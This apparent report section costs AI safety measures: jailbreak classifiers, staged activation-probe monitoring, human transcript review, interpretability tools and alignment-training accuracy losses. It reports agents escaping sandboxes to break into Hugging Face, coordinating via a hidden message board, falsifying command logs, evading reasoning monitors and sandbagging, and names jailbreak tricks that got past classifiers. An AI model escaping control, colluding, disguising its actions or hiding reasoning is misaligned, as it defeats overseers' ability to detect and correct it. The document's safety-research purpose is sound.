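Suppose an agent's typical task takes $1 of inference. The detector costs a thousandth of a cent per task and flags 2% of tasks. An investigation costs $3, and one investigation in 2,000 goes to a person, who spends $100 worth of time on it. Monitoring then costs an average of 6.1 cents per task, or 6.1% of the inference cost. Investigating every task would add 300% to the inference cost. Nearly all of the 6.1 cents pays for investigations, so halving the number of flags would save about 3 cents, while doubling the share of investigations that people review would add only a tenth of a cent.

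The first stage can also account for most of the cost. In an earlier system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model that cost three times as much to run. With the larger model's cost per exchange set to 1, the average cost was 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43, and the small model accounted for 77% of it. The researchers then replaced the small model with a probe that passed on 5.5% of traffic, which cut the average to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been.

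### The falling price of catching misuse

Anthropic developed these detectors to stop users from extracting instructions for chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier to read users' prompts and another to read the model's answers and cut off harmful ones partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. With them, the model refused over 95% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to inference compute and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

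Attackers later found ways around this version. Some scattered a forbidden question through computer code, and others had the model answer in riddles or code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had one classifier read the question and answer together. This halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses but took 50% more compute, so the team turned to stages and probes.

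Their published overheads are percentages of the previous system's cost. The third column below converts them to percentages of inference cost, assuming the previous system added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured.

| System | Cost relative to the previous generation | Approximate share of the guarded model's inference | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
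| Previous generation | 100% | 23.7% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reads question and answer | 150% | 36% | 8.9 |
| Small model first, larger model second | 27.8% | 6.6% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger model second | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.1 |

The conversion is approximate because the systems guarded different Claude models. The safety result in the last row is based on one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts, so the final system's advantage in safety is less certain than its advantage in cost. Some of the saving came from ordinary engineering, since a newer, better-optimised classifier had already cut the cost to a third without staging.

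The overheads don't include human labour. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful attack on the first one. Developers have to repeat some of this work whenever they change the classifier, but the amount of work doesn't grow with the number of queries.

Because these classifiers target misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by the model, they can help estimate the alignment tax but are not part of it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a developer could adapt the method to misaligned models by rewriting the list of forbidden content. That may work for some behaviour. However, while a request for a nerve agent usually appears in a single conversation, an AI agent could sabotage a project through hundreds of steps that each look ordinary. Detecting such sabotage requires a more capable investigator and much more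 reading.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute as a case is escalated. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

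OpenAI puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. If its detectors use as little compute as Anthropic's probes, almost all of the overhead goes to investigations. An investigator that uses as much compute as the activity it examines could then check about a fifth of all activity, and one that uses four times as much could check about a twentieth. OpenAI has not published how much compute its investigator uses relative to the activity it examines, or what share of activity it checks.

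OpenAI's monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all inference with tools for Astra, a stronger model unreleased at the time. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and customers will not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

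How much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total costs depends on the share of its compute that it monitors, which the company has not disclosed. If a quarter of its compute went to monitored inference, monitoring would add 5% to the total. In a reinforcement learning run, only generating the answers counts as inference, so if that takes half of the run's compute, monitoring adds 10% to the run.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitor picking up something concerning. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Keeping one person from each team on duty at all hours would take about 13 full-time staff, however few alerts there were.

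Under this rule, a shortage of reviewers can also waste compute. A hypothetical run on 10,000 chips costs $20,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. If staff take six hours to clear a false alarm, the run is paused for five and a half of them, which wastes $110,000 unless the chips can do other work.

### The cost in time

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

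If a developer releases a major model every six months, a two-week pause lengthens the cycle by about 8%. The cost in money is harder to estimate. Two weeks of OpenAI's planned $32 billion training budget for 2026 is about $1.2 billion, but the real cost was probably much lower because the pause covered only some of the training and the chips could do other work. Monitoring was only one reason for the pause.

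A developer might have avoided part of the delay by building and testing the monitor while training continued. The monitor's running cost would have been the same.

### How much people read

Human review remains affordable because people check only a tiny fraction of what AI agents do. Anthropic published figures on its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) summarises. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

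If a reviewer spends two hours on each of those 50 transcripts, the work takes 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. Reviewing each of the 100,000 flagged transcripts for ten minutes would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

Suppose instead that Claude Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens of each flagged transcript. This costs $20,000 a week at the listed price, while the 100 hours of human review would cost $10,000 at $100 an hour. The model costs only twice as much, although it reads 2,000 times as many transcripts.

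Having people review only a few transcripts is safe only if the ranking is good. If agents produce twice as much work next year and people still read 50 transcripts a week, each flagged transcript will have half the chance of reaching a person. Labour costs will stay the same, but the risk of missing something will rise. A developer could hire more reviewers, but to keep reading the same share of transcripts, it would have to increase the number of reviewers as fast as the number of agents.

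### Investigating what went wrong

A serious incident requires a much closer look. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, found during a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

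The investigators had around 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR estimates that this took roughly $400,000 in model usage, which OpenAI provided free. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would cost $72,000 even at $400 an hour, a lawyer's rate, so compute was probably the larger expense. The labor figure excludes the investigators' work away from OpenAI's offices and OpenAI's own investigation.

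This was difficult partly because the agents had learned to falsify their records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one command as another, though always on a small scale. Investigators therefore need a record that agents cannot alter, which adds to the data cost of keeping transcripts.

Searching for incidents that nobody has noticed can be even more expensive. According to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. If Opus 5.5 read 10,000 tokens of each transcript, a search of that size would cost nearly $10 million, even at Anthropic's half-price rate for work that can wait. A cheap filter that ruled out 99% of the transcripts would cut this to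 about $100,000, plus the cost of the filter.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Investigators rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and keeping that reasoning useful can require extra compute. OpenAI researchers have found that a small model that reasons at length can be easier to monitor than an equally capable large model that reasons briefly. The small model needs more inference compute, and the researchers call this extra compute the "monitorability tax."

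Compute per token grows in proportion to a model's parameters, so if a small model with N₁ parameters writes T₁ tokens to match a large model with N₂ parameters that writes T₂, the tax is approximately

(N₁ × T₁) / (N₂ × T₂) − 1.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 30 billion needs 5,000. The small model then uses 50% more inference compute than the large one, and this extra compute is the monitorability tax. Investigators also have five times as much reasoning to read, and the user may wait longer for an answer. But the small model costs less to train, so a developer that serves few queries might save money overall.

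Developers may also have to give up some training to keep a model's reasoning readable. The Next Web recounts OpenAI's earlier finding that monitoring a model's reasoning does not stop all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. This risk arises when developers use the monitor's verdicts in training, because a model that still misbehaves but stops writing about it then scores better. Developers can avoid this by leaving the reasoning out of the reward, but they then lose a direct way to correct bad reasoning.

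### Will monitoring need more spending?

The fall from 23.7% to around 0.8% suggests that monitoring takes fewer resources with practice, but the evidence on agents suggests the opposite. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless developers or governments intervened. The institute then tested frontier models for the properties that make them possible to monitor. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found many of these properties weakening, some faster than expected.

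In its summary of this work, the institute says models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that continues, developers will get less readable reasoning as a side effect of building more capable models. OpenAI has already released a model, GPT-6 Astra, that performs better and is better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

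Weaker evidence makes a staged monitor use more compute, mainly because more cases are passed on for investigation. The detector has to flag more harmless activity to catch the same amount of misbehaviour. If investigations account for almost all of OpenAI's 20% overhead, twice as many flags would raise it to nearly 40%. Each investigation may also take more compute if the investigator has to work out an agent's purpose from its actions alone.

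Spending more on the same monitor will not always help, because an investigator cannot read reasoning that the model never wrote. Developers would then need other evidence, such as output from tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, though the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Agents therefore look likely to need more spending on monitoring, but none of this research estimates how much.

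### Saving the expensive checks for dangerous actions

A developer might limit the extra compute by reserving its most compute-intensive checks for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If 0.1% of actions each take 100 times the usual compute, total compute rises by 0.1% × 99, or 9.9%. The tree of 781 model calls described in the last section would add 78% if a developer used it for one query in a thousand, and 7.8% for one in ten thousand.

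The calculation assumes that dangerous tasks take no longer than others. But the tasks that most need checking, such as training a new model or moving a large company's database, can take an agent days. If the dangerous 0.1% of tasks are 20 times as long as the rest, they account for about 2% of all compute, and the overhead rises from 9.9% to 194%.

Mistakes in choosing which actions to check are also expensive. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 1.1% of all actions then get the expensive check, for an overhead of 108%. Most of that money would be spent on checking harmless actions, and one dangerous action in 20 would still go through without the check.

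Some dangerous actions also look harmless when they happen. The agents in the Hugging Face incident set up their message board by creating directories in a store of software packages, which required only the permissions to install software. A system that checked only obviously dangerous actions would probably have ignored this. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board and exchanged over a thousand messages. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, and it responded to the incident by monitoring many more.

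Other harm may not involve any single dangerous action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats "diffuse sandbagging" separately from other threats. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. An AI that sandbagged across thousands of small research tasks could slow safety work without taking any step that deserved a hundredfold check.

The idea works best where a developer can restrict how dangerous actions are taken. Companies do this when they let only a few employees move money out of the bank account. A developer could likewise let agents copy a model's weights or change its monitoring software only through a service that runs the expensive checks every time. The developer would not have to guess which actions were dangerous, because agents would have no other way to take them.

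Closing off the other ways takes engineers' time rather than inference compute. OpenAI says securing its research environments required substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delays for its frontier research.

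## What do methods that explain or simplify a model's internals cost?

A model's internal activity may contain traces of reasoning that don't appear in its written output. Researchers can look for those traces in an ordinary model after training, or they can train a model with simpler internals from the start. One tool for examining ordinary models took under 600 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to build. The best-known design for a model with simpler internals needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability.

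### Splitting activity into features

A single one of a model's activations rarely has an obvious meaning, possibly because the model packs in more concepts than it has activations to hold them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack them. For a list of activations x, it calculates

f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where f is a much longer list of features, σ sets features below a threshold to zero, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

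‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features above zero),

so the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from only a few features. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language.

Training one autoencoder takes little compute. Its two weight matrices take about 12 × n × M × T FLOP to train, where n is the number of activations per token, M is the number of features and T is the number of training tokens. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, has about 3,500 activations per token in each layer. Training an autoencoder with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens therefore takes 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $60 at $2 per H100 chip-hour.

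Covering a whole model takes far more compute. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 autoencoders on three Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different values of λ. This took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which would cost about $87,000 at the same price. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the same project at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, a lower percentage because Gemma 2 9B took more compute to train than GPT-3. Both percentages cover work on three models, so neither is the overhead of explaining a single model.

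Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk so they could reuse them while trying different settings. One layer's activations for 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes. The researchers calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

That result depends on cheap disks. At $20 per terabyte per month, a plausible price for rented storage, 100 tebibytes would cost $2,200 a month. Running the 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B again would take about 100 chip-hours, or $200. All 20 pebibytes would cost $450,000 a month, five times the cost of the whole project's compute. A developer that rents its storage would do better to pay for the compute to regenerate the activations than to store them.

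In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the work to every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also trained networks that follow features across several layers. In the simplest version, compute grows with the square of the number of layers, so covering 40 layers takes 100 times as much as covering four. Specialised code reduced that increase to roughly tenfold. Even so, the team trained networks that cover all layers at once for only the two smallest models.

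### What the features leave out

The reconstruction x̂ is never exact. Lieberum and colleagues measured the error by replacing x with x̂ while the model ran and recording how much worse it became at predicting text. Researchers can express this loss as training compute by estimating how much compute would train a model that performs equally poorly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4, running with reconstructions from an autoencoder of 16 million features, performed about as well as a model trained on a tenth of the compute.

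Developers don't pay this cost if they use the autoencoder only to read the model, because the original activations still produce the answers. The missing 90% is a sign of how much the features fail to capture. It also looks worse in compute than in prediction error. Suppose a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, a rough early estimate for language models. A loss r times as high is then equivalent to training on a share

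r^(−20)

of the compute. A loss 12% higher corresponds to a tenth of the compute, and a loss just 1% higher corresponds to 82%. The last few per cent of prediction error therefore take a great deal of training to remove, and whatever the model learned in that time may be missing from the features.

### From human labels to model labels

Features come without names, so someone has to read the passages that activate each one most strongly and work out what those passages have in common. Researchers first did this themselves, but in 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

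Labelling features with a language model costs far less than paying people to do it. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features. If a person paid $45 an hour took five minutes to name each one, the work would take 2.5 million hours and cost $112 million. If Claude Opus 5.5 read 3,000 tokens of examples per feature and wrote a 100-token label, each label would cost 1.4 cents and all of them $420,000. That is still nearly five times the cost of the compute used to train the autoencoders. A developer can spend less by naming only the features that appear in the transcripts it is investigating.

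The remaining human work is checking whether the labels are good, and automated scores are a poor substitute for this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not separate trained networks from random ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

People can check a sample instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time. The labour in such a check doesn't grow with the number of explanations the model grades.

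### Reading the neurons directly

Developers could skip the second network if a model's own neurons were readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire studied the neurons of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which by the rule above is equivalent to training with 56% of the compute. AI agents then experimented on neurons and described what each one does. Given a neuron's description, a model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

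This approach avoids the training and storage that autoencoders need, but the agents' experiments use compute for every neuron. Researchers also disagree about how much of a model it can explain. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that we can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both could be right, since researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

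### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make those connections simple enough to follow. They trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each grid to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

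The researchers then looked for circuits, the small sets of connected parts that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average activity while keeping its predictions accurate. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

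The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

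Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability, for training and for inference. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers and do as much work for a zero as for any other weight. Better code could recover some of the lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

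One proposal is to build a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's level. GPT-3's training compute would cost about $440,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a sparse equivalent would cost between $44 million and $440 million. A large developer could pay that once for research, but it could not sell the resulting model because every answer would also take at least 100 times as much compute as a rival's. A legal cap on compute would also rule out such a design long before it affected an ordinary one.

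Explaining the circuits also takes labour. The team spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At $100 an hour, explaining 1,000 behaviours at that pace would cost about $800,000, and harder behaviours would take longer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that software could do some of this work, since its pipeline found explanations for a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time.

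*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that sparse models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Cheaper designs

Other designs simplify only part of the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. A layer just before the model's output represents more than 33,000 named concepts. The score for each possible next token is the sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unlabelled remainder, so a user can see which concepts raised the score and strengthen or weaken them.

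The concept layer holds 4% of the model's 8 billion parameters, and its share would fall below 1% in the largest models. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of compute and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. These are the company's own results, but this is the right way to measure an alignment tax because the models differed only in the interpretable part.

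Most of the additional cost is probably in the data. Guide Labs labelled over a trillion tokens of text with concepts. Having Opus 5.5 just read a trillion tokens would cost $4 million, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on Steerling's 1.35 trillion tokens would cost about $90,000. Guide Labs trained its own annotator instead. Other models can reuse the labelled text, which spreads the cost.

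Two other papers from 2026 also report modest overheads. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps most neurons inactive on each token, instead of removing weights, and finds that a moderately wider network can make up for the lost ability. Its evidence that the neurons are readable comes partly from an automated interpretability score, though such scores may not mean much. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that matches images with text. The sparse model performs comparably to the original, with 14% more parameters in the part that processes images. Memory is a tighter limit there, since the expanded activations filled 80-gigabyte chips.

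### Translating activity into text

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described Google DeepMind's turn towards methods that researchers can test on concrete safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had aimed to break models down into parts and describe how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Researchers are finding it feasible to translate internal activity into text, though a complete account has proved difficult.

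Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one such translator from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, so nobody has to label anything. Before this stage, the researchers trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, because the descriptions were nonsense without it.

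For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which costs about $1,150. If compute grew in proportion to parameters, the cost for a trillion-parameter model would be about $43,000. The translator seems to keep working when developers fine-tune the model further, so they may not need a new one for every version.

Running the translator is much more expensive, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. If it reads k of the T tokens in a transcript, the overhead is roughly

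500 × k / T

of the compute that generated the transcript. Reading every token would add 50,000%. At Opus 5.5's output price, each description costs one cent, so a full reading of 10,000 tokens costs $100. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer readings impractical, and they usually read only a sample.

Sampling can miss what matters. The researchers read 50 random tokens per transcript to see whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In one test about blackmail, this detected suspicion less often than simply reading the model's answers, because the suspicion occupied only a small part of a long response. If the relevant activity occupies a share s of the tokens, k random readings all miss it with probability

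(1 − s)^k.

When s = 1%, 50 readings miss it 61% of the time. Getting the miss rate below 5% takes about 300 readings, which raises the cost per transcript from 50 cents to $3.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, a lens that uses a single linear map at each layer to show which concepts a model is representing. The lens takes far less compute than writing 500 tokens, but it produces a list of words instead of an explanation. A developer could use it on many tokens and save the full translator for the suspicious ones, much as live monitors use low-compute activation detectors to decide what to investigate.

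### Does the cheaper approach give enough assurance?

Explaining a model after training takes less compute than using a weight-sparse model, mainly because it leaves the model unchanged. Developers spend compute on the explanation once per model, or only on the tokens they choose to examine, while a weight-sparse model needs extra compute for everything it does. The methods that take less compute also explain less. Steerling-8B, for example, shows how concepts affect its output, but not how the ordinary network inside it determines which concepts are active.

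A partial explanation can be enough to find a problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translator's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was actually a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in another language. The descriptions only had to provide a lead, which the researchers could confirm in the training data.

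In a harder test, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with the translator succeeded more often than those without it, and they sometimes did so without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the belief that connected them.

Showing that a model has no hidden aim is much harder. The translator sometimes invents details, and it may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Madsen and colleagues point out a related weakness in probes, which can show that information is present in a model's activity but not that the model uses it. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

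Weight-sparse circuits offer stronger evidence because researchers can test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a task. Removing the quotation-mark circuit ruins the model's performance on that task, while freezing everything else does not. But this evidence comes from simple tasks in small models, and even there, some parts of the more complex circuits have several functions. This resource-intensive approach gives better assurance, but not yet for deployed models.

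As a compromise, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one only in a narrow range of situations, such as those involving deception. In early experiments, they changed a feature in the sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary model, which became more likely to choose a different quotation mark. If the narrow range needed a thousandth of the original training text, and each token took a thousand times as much compute, training the sparse model would take about as much compute as pretraining the ordinary one. The developer would have to choose the situations well, because the sparse model would provide no information about deception outside them.

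## How much ability does alignment training take away, and does the burden grow with model size?

Training a model to behave differently can also change its abilities. In 2025, training on a thousand safety examples cut one reasoning model's average accuracy from 63% to 32%. Later experiments recovered much of this kind of loss with very little compute. The first measurements across model sizes suggest that larger models need fewer corrective examples than smaller ones.

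### How researchers measure the loss

Let J₀ be a model's test score before alignment training and J₁ its score after. The tax in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* is J₀ − J₁, which is negative when the score improves. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only losses:

tax = max(0, J₀ − J₁).

Counting gains as negative alignment tax lowers the average. If one model loses 10 points and another gains 10, the average tax is zero when the gain counts as a tax of -10 points and 5 points when it counts as zero.

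Neither formula accounts for how safe the model has become, and a developer can make any model safe by training it to refuse everything. Canale avoids both problems by measuring the loss at a fixed safety target that also limits how often a model may refuse harmless requests. Canale would then convert the lost points into training compute by estimating how much less compute would have produced an equally weak model of the same family. Leike's conversion uses extra inference instead.

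### Losses and gains in 2022

After RLHF, GPT-3 did worse on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag (a test of predicting how a scene continues), and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced all these losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Labellers liked its answers as much as those of the model trained without the added text.

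This repair made up for the lost ability with extra compute, equal to roughly 1.4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model needed no extra text, but it made the answers score much lower on the reward model and never fully restored the reading scores.

The losses mattered less to customers than the list of tests suggests. SQuAD and DROP test how well a model answers questions about a supplied passage. Such questions made up only 2.6% of the customer prompts OpenAI sampled, while requests to write something made up 45.6%.

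Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the effect of RLHF on ability depended on model size. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on seven benchmarks of knowledge, science, trivia and text completion. RLHF lowered the average score of small models but raised it for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, a gain the researchers called an alignment bonus. RLHF on ordinary conversations also improved the larger models' Python programming.

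The bonus appeared only when the prompt contained just the question. With worked examples added, the large models scored about the same with and without RLHF. RLHF may therefore have taught them to recognise what kind of answer is expected, which the examples also show, rather than new knowledge. In programming, a good prompt helped the original model slightly more than RLHF did.

Bai and colleagues expected that larger models forget less during fine-tuning, which would explain part of the difference between large and small models. They also noted that people had mostly judged answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited large models better. The multiple-choice format they used tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores, which exaggerates the difference.

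The bonus is also measured against a raw pretrained model, so a competitor that trained its model to be helpful but not harmless would probably have gained much of it too. They also tested the conflict between the two aims separately. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training a reward model, its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion.

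### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

The next large losses appeared in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three such models with 32 billion parameters, all derived from the ordinary model Qwen-32B-instruct. They fine-tuned each with five passes through 1,000 safety examples.

The comparison covers two safety training datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning about the request before the answer. The table below shows the results for s1.1-32B. Accuracy is the average over two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, and the last column is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

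| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had added 23 points of accuracy but also made the model give harmful answers much more often. DirectRefusal fixed the harmful answers but took away 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than before reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and took away 7 points. Part of that loss may be chance, since one of the mathematics tests has only 30 questions and the model's score on it fell by three.

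The other two models lost about 15 points each on the science test after training on DirectRefusal. SafeChain had less consistent effects. A distilled version of DeepSeek R1 lost only one point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Training on eight H200 chips took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. That is about 1.3 and 2 chip-hours, or a few dollars of compute. Almost all of the burden was lost ability, which would not appear in a budget for chips, data and wages.

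Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate step. Large developers don't have to separate the two. DeepSeek, for example, described a final stage of reinforcement learning for R1 that was meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues also tested only whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a small part of alignment.

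### Getting the lost ability back

SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the model that lost only one point was also derived from DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written itself.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. The researchers had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained the model on the rest. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and answered safely 38.3% of the time on three safety tests.

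| Safety data | Accuracy, original examples | Accuracy, rewritten examples | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The best rewritten dataset recovered 30 of the 39 accuracy points lost with DirectRefusal, leaving the model 9 points below its original score. Rewriting also made the model somewhat less safe. On one set of jailbreaks, safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

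The repair takes almost no compute. Having the model rewrite 1,000 examples at 5,000 tokens each would cost about 10 cents at the chip speed assumed earlier for training, or about a dollar if generating text used the chip a tenth as efficiently.

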